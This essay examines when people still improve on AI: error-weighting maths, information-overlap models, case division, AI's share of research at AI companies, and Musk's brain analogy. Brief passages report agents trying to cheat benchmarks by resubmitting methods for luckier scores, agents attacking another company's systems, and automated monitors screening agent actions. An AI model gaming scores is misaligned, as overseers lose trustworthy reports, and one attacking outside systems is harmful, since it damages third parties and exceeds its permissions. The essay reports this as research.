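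Dividing the work does not always help. In the third experiment, by Lai and colleagues (2022), an AI system summarised a post and a person edited the summary. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than those people wrote themselves (5.8). Across the three experiments, the average gain over the better of person and AI working alone was 0.22, with zero well inside the confidence interval.

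All three also used systems from before mid-2023, so the gains may not carry over to current ones. Hemmer's method depends on finding images that the person is more likely than the model to classify correctly. A better model would leave fewer such images, but there could still be some even if it were far more accurate overall.

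## When can a less accurate human still add something?

Lee's therapists and Hemmer's participants were less accurate than the AI they worked with, but they still improved its results. A team can do this by blending the person's estimate with the AI's, so that some of their errors cancel out, or by giving each case to whichever partner handles it better.

### Blending two estimates

Suppose a doctor and an AI system both estimate how many days a patient will need to recover from an operation. Neither guesses too high or too low on average. The typical size of their errors (the standard deviation) is s<sub>H</sub> for the doctor and s<sub>A</sub> for the AI. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if one partner's error gives no hint of the other's, and 1 if they always err together. If the team gives the doctor's estimate a weight of w and the AI's estimate the remaining 1 − w, its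 average squared error is

w²s<sub>H</sub>² + (1 − w)²s<sub>A</sub>² + 2w(1 − w) r s<sub>H</sub>s<sub>A</sub>

The last term grows with r because errors in the same direction do not cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the doctor's best weight:

w = (s<sub>A</sub>² − r s<sub>A</sub>s<sub>H</sub>) / (s<sub>A</sub>² + s<sub>H</sub>² − 2r s<sub>A</sub>s<sub>H</sub>)

This is positive only if s<sub>A</sub> / s<sub>H</sub> is greater than r. If the doctor's errors are twice as large as the AI's, her estimates should get some weight as long as r is below 0.5. If they are ten times as large, r has to be below 0.1. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) interprets this kind of solution geometrically. The doctor helps if moving from the AI's estimates towards hers corrects the AI's errors on the whole.

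The table shows the results for a doctor whose typical error is 10 days.

| AI's error (days) | Correlation r | Doctor's best weight | Team's error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 4.78 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.995 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the best weight for the doctor's estimate drops to zero when the AI's error falls from 5 days to 2, even though she is as accurate as before. If the hospital still gives her estimate a weight of 0.3, the team's error is 3.56 days, compared with 2 for the AI alone. That weight was already slightly too high when the AI's error was 5 days, because any weight more than twice the best one makes the team less accurate than the AI alone.

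If the doctor's errors are uncorrelated with the AI's, her estimate always deserves some weight, but its benefit shrinks quickly as the AI improves. When the AI is typically off by five days, including her estimate reduces the error by about half a day. When the AI is typically off by one day, it reduces the error by only about seven minutes, too little for a hospital to pay for her time.

### How correlated are the errors?

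Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and neural networks classify the same noisy pictures. They estimated that confidence in each label had a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Correlations in confidence are only a rough guide to correlations between errors in numerical estimates. If r were 0.4 in the hospital example and the AI's error were 5 days, the best weight for the doctor's estimate would be only 0.06, and the team's error would be 4.97 days.

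The hospital could also buy a second AI system instead of asking the doctor. Two systems that each have an error of 5 days, with a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, have an average error of 4.61 days when combined. That is better than the 4.78 days for the doctor and one system at a correlation of 0.2. Steyvers and colleagues accounted for this alternative by counting a pair of one person and one network as complementary only if it beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Many mixed pairs did, because people and networks made different kinds of mistakes.

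*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether neuroscientists and three language models could tell a study's real abstract from a version with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the scientists, but adding a human improved every team of models. Adding a human to a single model also helped more than adding another model. The researchers gave more weight to confident answers when combining them, and without this weighting, teams with a human no longer reliably did better.

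Yáñez and colleagues used versions of Llama 2, released in 2023. They deliberately avoided the best models available because a vastly superior model might leave nothing for people to add, and they expect the benefit to shrink as models improve. Their result is therefore good evidence that a slightly less accurate person can help, but not that people still help today's models on this task.

Evidence on newer models is less encouraging. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench questions and 0.22 for predictions of the results of social science experiments. The 0.96 probably overstates how alike people and models think, because when an event surprises everyone, all the forecasters are wrong in the same direction, however differently they reasoned.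 Instructing the model to argue against the obvious answer reduced the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but the −0.34 was the only negative correlation among 12 combinations of instructions and tasks.

Finding the right weight requires knowing r and the size of both errors, and the AI's error changes with every new model. Byun and Wilder studied people who do not know how accurate their AI is. If their errors are negatively correlated with the AI's, and they know the AI is at least somewhat informative, they can use it in a way that is guaranteed to improve their decisions. If the correlation is positive, the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough, or their own judgement poor enough, to offset the correlation.

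### When the AI knows what the person knows

A correlation between errors often comes from shared evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model this by treating everything one could learn about a case as a large number of cues, such as test results or remarks by the patient. All the cues are equally informative, and each partner averages the ones it has. Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human also has:

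λ = (cues that both have) / (cues that the AI has)

The hospital example fits this model well. Suppose the doctor has ten cues and the AI has 40, including four of hers. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of cues, so her errors are twice as large as the AI's, and the correlation between their errors is 0.2. An AI with an error of 2 days would need 250 cues, and the correlation would still be 0.2 only if those included all ten of the doctor's. Her best weight would then be zero because she would have no cue that the AI lacked. In this model, a person should get a positive weight whenever she has even one cue that the AI lacks, however much more accurate the AI is.

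The doctor can help more by giving the AI her cues than by having her estimate averaged with its own. If she told the 40-cue system the six cues that only she knew, its error would fall to 4.66 days, compared with 4.78 days for the best average of their two estimates. Lee's therapists contributed in much the same way.

Amin and colleagues assume that the doctor sees the AI's estimate and treats it as independent of her own, which is one of the mistakes Agarwal found among radiologists. She knows how accurate she and the AI each are, but she double-counts the cues they share.

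The model measures accuracy as precision, which is one divided by the average squared error. Let τ<sub>0</sub> be the precision of what everyone knows before looking at the case, such as the usual recovery time. The doctor's cues add τ<sub>H</sub> and the AI's add τ<sub>A</sub>. The average squared errors are then:

- Doctor alone: 1 / (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>)
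- Doctor with AI: 1 / T + 2λτ<sub>A</sub> / T², where T = τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>

The term with λ is the penalty for overlap, which is zero when the partners share no cues. Comparing the first and third errors shows that the AI's advice helps the doctor once τ<sub>A</sub> exceeds (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)(2λ − 1). If she already knows less than half of the AI's information, this threshold is below zero, so even a weak AI helps. Comparing the second and third errors gives another threshold, above which the AI does better without her. This threshold falls as overlap rises.

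The next table gives the thresholds when τ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub> are both 1, so the AI's precision is a multiple of the doctor's.

| Overlap λ | Doctor alone is best | Doctor with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Never | Below 3.11 | Above 3.11 |
| 0.45 | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

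At low overlap, the AI assists the doctor from the start and eventually replaces her. At moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, because the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of the new information. A better AI helps her, and a still better one replaces her. At high overlap (above 0.75 with these values), assistance is never the best arrangement, so the hospital should rely on the doctor until the AI overtakes her, then on the AI.

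Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually outperforms human-AI collaboration if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. The second condition matters because, in their model, a doctor who allowed correctly for the overlap between her cues and the AI's would never make the result worse, and would improve it whenever she had a cue of her own. But the model leaves out the cost of her time, so a hospital might still stop consulting her.

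The conclusion also holds only if the AI can get enough information to reach the threshold. At an overlap of 0.20, it needs more than three times the doctor's precision. If the records and sensors available to it hold only twice as much information as she has, the doctor with AI remains the best arrangement, despite her double counting. The thresholds in each row also assume that overlap stays the same as the AI improves. Amin and colleagues show that this is roughly true if the AI picks up cues at random from a fixed pool. In practice, developers are more likely to start with what hospitals already record, which doctors tend to know too, and enlarge the pool later.

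Double counting alone does little harm when the AI is much more accurate than the human. In the hospital example, a doctor who correctly judged her own accuracy and the AI's but ignored the overlap would give herself a weight of 0.04 when working with the AI whose error is 2 days, and the team's error would be 2.04 days. The weight of 0.3 that raises the error to 3.56 days comes from the doctor overrating herself, which the model does not include.

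Doctors seem to overrate themselves. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In four of the studies, all with simulated AI advice, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the final decisions were less accurate than the AI in all four. The paper calls this a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting an AI that is usually right.

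Their counts across those four studies suggest instead that doctors too rarely accepted the AI's corrections. Doctors who were wrong when the AI was right changed their answer only 34 per cent of the time. They had not stopped correcting the AI, since those who were right when it was wrong kept their answer 86 per cent of the time.

### Dividing the cases

A person who is less accurate than an AI system overall can still help if she is more accurate on some recognisable kind of case. The team can then decide case by case whom to rely on, instead of always blending the two estimates. In an approach called learning to defer, developers train an AI system to pass some cases to a person. Hemmer's image classifier worked in a similar way.

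Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, illustrate this with a doctor and an algorithm that grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The patients are split evenly between two types. The table shows the average error, in grades, for the doctor and the algorithm, with a final column added for a team that always relies on the better partner.

| Patients | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor using algorithm | Perfect division |
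|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.275 |

The doctor using the algorithm puts a weight of 0.25 on her own judgement for type 1 and 0.75 for type 2. These weights are far from perfect, but they are good enough for the combination to beat the algorithm alone. In another example, a doctor and an algorithm have the same overall averages, but the doctor relies on her own judgement mostly for the patients she is worse at. The combined error is 0.79, which is worse than either alone.

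Whether the doctor improves on the algorithm depends on the weight on her judgement multiplied by how much larger her error is than the algorithm's, averaged across patient types. The product is 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24, for type 1 and 0.75 × −0.45, or about −0.34, for type 2. The average is −0.05, which equals the change in the error. She helps only if this average is negative, so she has to give her judgement more weight where she has the advantage.

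Donahue and colleagues assume that the team's error on each type of case lies between the two partners' errors, which rules out any gain from errors cancelling. Under this assumption, they prove that the team cannot beat both partners if one is at least as good as the other on every type of case, or if the doctor gives herself the same weight on all of them. These results apply only to the gain from relying on the right partner, so they are consistent with the hospital example, where a constant weight of 0.14 reduced the error because the partners' errors partly cancelled.

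That gain is limited because, as Ferrario points out, a team that picks one partner's answer can at best match the better partner on each case. An average, by contrast, can beat both when one guess is too high and the other too low. But dividing cases can work even if both partners find the same cases hard, as long as their relative advantage varies from case to case.

Using the algorithm may also redistribute errors between patients. In the example, the doctor's error for patients of type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46 when she uses it. Donahue and colleagues prove that a team that beats both partners on average can never improve on the unaided human for every type. If the types correspond to, say, ethnic groups, a hospital might reject the arrangement with the lowest average error.

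As the AI improves, there are fewer cases worth passing to a person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and the human is right the "opportunity". It equals the AI's error rate multiplied by the human's accuracy on the cases that the AI gets wrong. If the AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and a doctor would get half of those right, perfect division would prevent five errors. If the AI is wrong in two, it would prevent one, and the team would have to find that one case among a hundred. The managers in the chess simulations struggled with the same problem when one partner was much stronger. (Giving people work that AI does better, to free the AI for something else, is a matter of costs and not of accuracy.)

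### Information the AI cannot get

A less accurate person can most easily spot an AI's mistakes when they have information that the AI lacks. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema as usual, when he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg can see that the prediction is wrong, even if they are usually a worse forecaster than the formula. Similarly, a nurse who knows that a patient with prostate cancer looks after his wife can correct his recovery plan without knowing much about cancer.

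Private information of this kind is the best reason to expect a less accurate person to keep improving results. Other advantages, such as a better eye for certain images, can disappear when developers train a better model on the same data, but training can't give a model information about a conversation it has no record of. This advantage lasts only if people keep collecting such information, keep it independent, and remain the only ones who have it.

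Working with AI can make people's judgments less independent. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports that people who constantly saw an algorithm's advice learned to imitate its past predictions, even in guesses they made before seeing its next advice. In the hospital example, if this raised the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5, the doctor's best weight beside the 5-day AI would fall from 0.14 to zero, even though neither's accuracy had changed. A hospital that monitored only her accuracy would miss this, so *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* recommends measuring people's accuracy separately for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong. Showing people advice less often might help preserve their independence. In the 2022 experiment, people who received advice only at selected times also responded to it more.

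Advice can also stop people from looking for information. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a doctor who sees an AI's advice and then decides how much further investigation is worth the effort. In their example, a treatment helps severely ill patients a lot and low-risk patients a little, but harms patients with a contraindication. Without the AI, the doctor would investigate before choosing. Some advice makes her confident enough to skip the investigation, and her decisions get worse on average because she misses what the tests would have shown.

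She is acting rationally, because she bears the effort herself, while harm in the model is measured only by the quality of the decision. Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when there are only two conditions to distinguish, so the risk depends on the kind of decision. Still, their work suggests that a nurse whose software has already recommended a plan may never ask who is at home with the patient.

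Even if people keep collecting information, they have to combine it with the AI's. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies an algorithm that chooses which facts about a case to show a person, without knowing what else she has learned. If she reasons correctly, the designer can plan for someone with no private information, because that is the worst case. This isn't guaranteed if she reasons naively, so her private information may not help.

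People will know some things that an AI doesn't, but for how long depends on the kind of information. If a hospital recorded and transcribed conversations, its AI would have what the nurse knows about the patient's wife, and a system that talks to patients could ask him about her. AI could probably get much of what doctors learn from conversation in these ways, perhaps soon. What a doctor learns by touch or from watching a patient walk is harder to record, but cameras and other sensors can capture some of it, and hospitals will install them if the improvement is worth the cost.

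Other information may stay private because people want it to. A patient might tell a nurse about his drinking only if she agrees to leave it out of his records, and he might refuse to let anyone record the conversation. Better sensors would not change that, although some patients may prefer confiding in a machine. New private information also keeps appearing, since every patient's life includes things that no system has recorded yet. So there may always be some private information, but it may not be enough to justify a doctor's or nurse's time.

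Having private information also doesn't entitle someone to the final say. The nurse can type her remark into the patient's file and leave the plan to the AI. The calculation with the six extra cues suggests that this would often work better than averaging her view with the AI's. She would need to take part in the decision only if she could not put what she knew into words, or if the system could not use it properly.

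## How much work have people already handed to AI, and what have they kept?

A nurse who adds a note to a patient's file and lets an AI system make the plan no longer does the planning, but her note still improves the result. Programmers and AI researchers have moved furthest towards this arrangement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company's AI model, Claude, wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic accepted into its systems.

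Other businesses hand over whole tasks too. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic distinguished automation, in which people delegate a task to Claude, from working through the task with it. Automation made up about half of the use on its chat site and 77 per cent of businesses' use through the interface that lets software call Claude. These figures don't show how carefully anyone checked the results.

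### What AI companies have handed over

In September 2026 Anthropic published a trial version of an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes four of the levels:

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI |
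| AL3 ("collaborates") | AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, decides what work it needs, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it, with no person involved |

Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. By then, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Anthropic found none at AL5.

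The index can count Claude as leading the work even when a researcher chose the problem, wrote a short prompt and looked over the result. Claude could therefore lead all of Anthropic's research while people still decided what every project was for. Choosing the problem and deciding to deploy the solution make up most of the difference between AL4 and AL5. The index shows people rapidly handing over the execution of research, but it doesn't show them handing over these decisions.

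Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Those records may leave out much human work, such as a conversation in which two researchers drop a bad idea. The rise since February is probably too large to be just rating error, but the 26 per cent figure is a rough estimate by an interested party.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, OpenAI claims that it now has an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities", and that they also assess ideas and results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

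By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This ratio doesn't measure how much each contributed, because an hour of an agent's time is not worth the same as an hour of a person's. The human share of all work can also fall without anyone doing less, because agents do some work that nobody would otherwise have done. In a study of Anthropic's staff, such extra work made up 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude, according to a summary by sanand0, in *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*.

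OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. All types had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This fits the claim that people set the priorities, though the amount of text is a poor measure of planning. An agent's single line recommending that the team abandon an experiment could matter more than the thousands of lines of code it wrote for that experiment.

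People have lost some of the work of helping each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

### How often people step in

Agents at OpenAI still need a lot of human guidance. People intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but they include tasks on which someone stepped in, so the rise could mean that agents had become more reliable on their own or that researchers had become better at helping them. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

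Researchers also intervene for different reasons. They may correct a mistake, supply a fact the agent lacks, or change their minds about what they want. Better agents should need fewer corrections, but they can't prevent people from changing their minds. OpenAI's figures combine all these kinds of intervention, so they don't show how much of the steering would remain if agents stopped making mistakes.

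A fall in interventions does not prove that people have become less necessary. The study of Anthropic's staff found that the number of actions Claude took in a row without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. Claude may have needed less help, or engineers may have trusted it more than they should have. The recruiters who read résumés less carefully when they had a better AI system would also have intervened less often.

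People do very little of the routine monitoring themselves. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could take it, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, reached a person. People still do other checking, including code review, which has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder.

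### Agents with a question but no score

The companies' figures don't show whether agents could manage without human judgement if people let them try. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to specialised processors. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

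The agents searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They did all the engineering except for fixing one software bug, which the researchers had to do. The authors still rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the authors' own, but the agents abandoned promising ones after small, weak tests. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they had recognized that their papers weren't good enough.

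The agents knew because they had asked another AI agent to review their drafts. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the flaws that the human experts later identified. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. AI may therefore already be better at judging research than at acting on those judgements, which would weaken the case that people will remain the judges. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

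Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways in a repeat of one study, so the problem is less likely to be peculiar to Claude or its software. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

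Before the experiment, the researchers asked colleagues what would happen. Nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors. They worked on AI research, evaluation and policy, but they were wrong about which part of the job the agents could already do. Fitts and his colleagues made a similar mistake in 1951 when they listed what people do better than machines.

### Agents with a score to improve

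Agents have done much better when people gave them a way to measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a study, carried out partly at Anthropic, of ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. One is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. For each behaviour, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and saw how it scored on several benchmarks (standard tests). They shared results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

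For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven of these problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. On three of the seven problems, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's general abilities, a flaw that researchers might have fixed if they could have tried again.

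A second, more informative comparison is between 30 runs that the researchers started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the marginal contribution of the human starting idea, in the sense used for the hospital, was close to zero.

Both groups of agents still drew on human ideas. They read the same published research, and 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy built on a single existing approach. The experiment shows that an expert's new suggestion added little to what experts had already published. Someone would have to write the first papers on a problem with no such literature, and agents might do worse on it.

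People also chose the benchmarks, which mattered because when agents worked on only one benchmark, their gains did not carry over to other tests. Some agents tried to cheat, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. An AI monitor caught such attempts in 2.4 per cent of cases, but people had designed the rules and hidden tests that made cheating difficult.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
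|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | People | People |
| Who proposed the methods | AI | AI |
| Measure of success | Experts' judgement of a paper | Benchmarks that people chose |
| Feedback along the way | AI reviews | A score after each attempt |
| Result | Experts rejected both papers | AI beat the best human idea on all seven problems |

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast. The most likely explanation is the feedback, because an agent with a reliable score can make up for poor judgement by trying many things and keeping what works. This is an inference, since the studies also differed in other ways, including how many agents worked together and how hard the problems were.

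### Will people go on choosing problems and judging results?

Researchers use "taste" for the sense of which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic called it people's comparative advantage for now, according to gentic.news. But when Anthropic compared people's choices of the next step in research sessions with its models' choices, its best model picked the better step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The projects were already under way, so the result doesn't show that the model would have chosen better projects.

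Taste includes two abilities that are easy to confuse. One is predicting which experiment will work or which result will hold up. Later events show whether these predictions were right, so developers can train an AI system on the outcomes, and there is no obvious reason why people should remain better at this. The other is deciding what is worth finding out, for instance whether to spend the next year making a model safer or cheaper. Better predictions help with that decision but don't settle it, because people with the same predictions may still want different things.

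AI looks likely to take over the predictive part of taste next, at least where results come quickly. People may keep it longer where results come slowly or where nobody agrees on what success is, but slow feedback does not guarantee them a role. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that people and AI agents may miss the same systematic errors on loosely defined research tasks. People might then keep the job of judging results because nobody could show that they were bad at it.

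Companies also have a growing incentive to automate whatever people keep. If people keep a fraction f of the work and AI does the rest instantly, output can rise to at most 1/f times its old level. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, discussed this kind of limit in a 2026 personal post. If coding took half of researchers' time and the rest of their work went no faster, even free and instant coding would only double their output. The remaining work would then take up all their time, so any further gain would have to come from speeding up that work or handing it to AI.

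Some evidence suggests that this limit isn't binding yet. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and found that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People were still in control, and much of the gain came from using AI as a research assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. It found no significant bottleneck to further progress.

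Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

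Staff surveys don't settle the question either. Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Taken literally, that would mean they had kept at most a twelfth of their former work. But in May 2026 METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

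A better test would be to repeat the study by Kirgis and colleagues with each new model, which would show whether experts' ratings of the papers were rising or had stalled. Another would be to mix strong and weak unpublished papers and see whether AI reviewers can tell them apart. Companies could also withhold human interventions from a random sample of low-risk tasks and compare the results, to measure what the interventions add instead of how often they happen. If the results got worse only where a person would have changed the goal, then people would be contributing little besides goals. If the results also got worse in other cases, and kept doing so with each new model, that would be good evidence for a lasting human advantage in judgement.

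None of these tests would show who ought to decide whether to deploy a model or stop training it. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked another company's systems. An AI system might predict the consequences of such a pause better than OpenAI's managers, but the decision would still be theirs unless they, or someone with power over them, handed it over.

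## Do people stand to AI as the limbic system stands to the cortex?

OpenAI's managers can already pause a model that knows more than they do about chemistry or programming. If AI systems outperformed people at everything, people could keep steering them only if a less intelligent party can direct a much more intelligent one. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI and co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, thinks this happens in every human brain, where the limbic system directs the more intelligent cortex.

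In popular accounts, the limbic system is a group of structures deep in the brain that produce emotions and urges, while the cortex, the folded outer layer, handles thinking and planning. In *Elon Musk*, a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk described the combination as "a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it". He said that "the dumb thing controls the smart thing", though one would expect the reverse. As an example, he said that people put a huge amount of thought into having sex without having children, because sex satisfies the limbic system.

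Musk then added digital superintelligence as a third layer above the cortex. The cortex is far more intelligent than the limbic system, yet the two work well together, and he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. This gave him hope that a superintelligence could coexist peacefully with both.

Two years earlier, Tim Urban had described the layered brain in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a long Wait But Why essay on Musk's company. He drew the layers as three bosses who arrived one after another: a reptilian brain that keeps the body alive, a limbic system that adds emotions, and a cortex that reasons. Urban was more concerned than Musk about which layer should be in charge. He wrote that the limbic system will quickly ruin your life if you let it run things too much, and called gaining control over it the core human struggle.

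At first Musk used the analogy to argue for merging with AI. In 2018, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, *Elon Musk*, he said that the cortex is "mostly in service to the limbic system". The collection also quotes him saying that if billions of people merged with AI, the outcome would be "the sum of human will". In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he says that phones and computers already form a third layer, in addition to the limbic system and the cortex.

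By 2024, Elon Musk was using the analogy to describe what role people might still have, without the idea of merging with AI through implants. *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become 'kinda like a hobby'* (Pringle, 2024) reports that he asked a Paris conference whether life would have meaning if computers and robots did everything better. "There's perhaps still a role for humans in that we give AI meaning," he said. He suggested that AI might work to please the cortex, which works to please the limbic system.

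The argument from this analogy is that a simple system can direct a far more capable one, as happens in every human brain, so people could direct AI. One working example is enough to refute the claim that the more intelligent party always takes charge. But it doesn't show what such an arrangement needs to work, so we have to look at what does the steering in the brain, and how.

### From three layers to two subsystems

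The layered picture comes from the neurologist Paul MacLean, whose "triune brain" theory became popular in the 1960s and 1970s with help from the astronomer Carl Sagan. MacLean held that evolution added a limbic system on top of a reptilian brain, and later the neocortex on top of both. Neuroscientists have since rejected this account. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, explains why in *Two subsystems* (2026), part of a series on brain-like AI. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three layers, including the neocortex. The theory also groups brain regions in ways that match neither what they do nor how they develop in the embryo.

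The limbic system and the cortex evolved together from the start, which takes away some of the analogy's appeal. The brain is not an example of an older system gaining a more intelligent one and keeping control of it, which is roughly what people would have to do with AI.

Byrnes thinks a version with two parts survives. More than 90 per cent of the brain by volume is a learning subsystem, which produces useless output early in life and improves with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a steering subsystem, which runs mostly on innate rules. The two schemes sort the brain quite differently:

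| Part of the brain | MacLean's layer | Byrnes's subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | Reptilian | Steering |
| Basal ganglia | Reptilian | Mostly learning |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic | Steering |
| Amygdala | Limbic | Learning |
| Hippocampus | Limbic | Learning |
| Neocortex | Neocortex | Learning |

Byrnes groups the amygdala, which popular writing treats as the home of fear, with the cortex as part of the brain's learning system. If he is right, most of what Musk calls the limbic system doesn't do the steering, and Musk's analogy should be about the hypothalamus and brainstem.

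Some innate rules directly produce behaviour, such as goosebumps in the cold, while others send a reward to the learning subsystem. Byrnes suggests that people and squirrels have broadly similar learning algorithms, but that a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts. Similar learners therefore end up with very different skills, just as one AI algorithm can learn either chess or Go depending on what its developers reward.

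A crude signal can train a sophisticated learner because it needs to convey only whether things went better or worse than expected. In temporal-difference learning, a method used in AI, the learner keeps an estimate V of the future reward it can expect from each situation. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

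Here γ is a number between zero and one that gives later rewards less weight. If δ is positive, the learner raises its estimate for s and becomes more likely to repeat what it did. Some dopamine neurons respond much as this formula predicts, according to an Asterisk essay on Byrnes's theory. Whatever produces r does not have to understand how the learner earned it, and this is the sound part of Musk's analogy.

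Decent evidence supports the general picture. The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had to specify the steering subsystem in detail but could leave the cortex to learn. Other researchers have traced circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated mice seek company. However, the essay also says that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated, and that testing it might take years of brain mapping.

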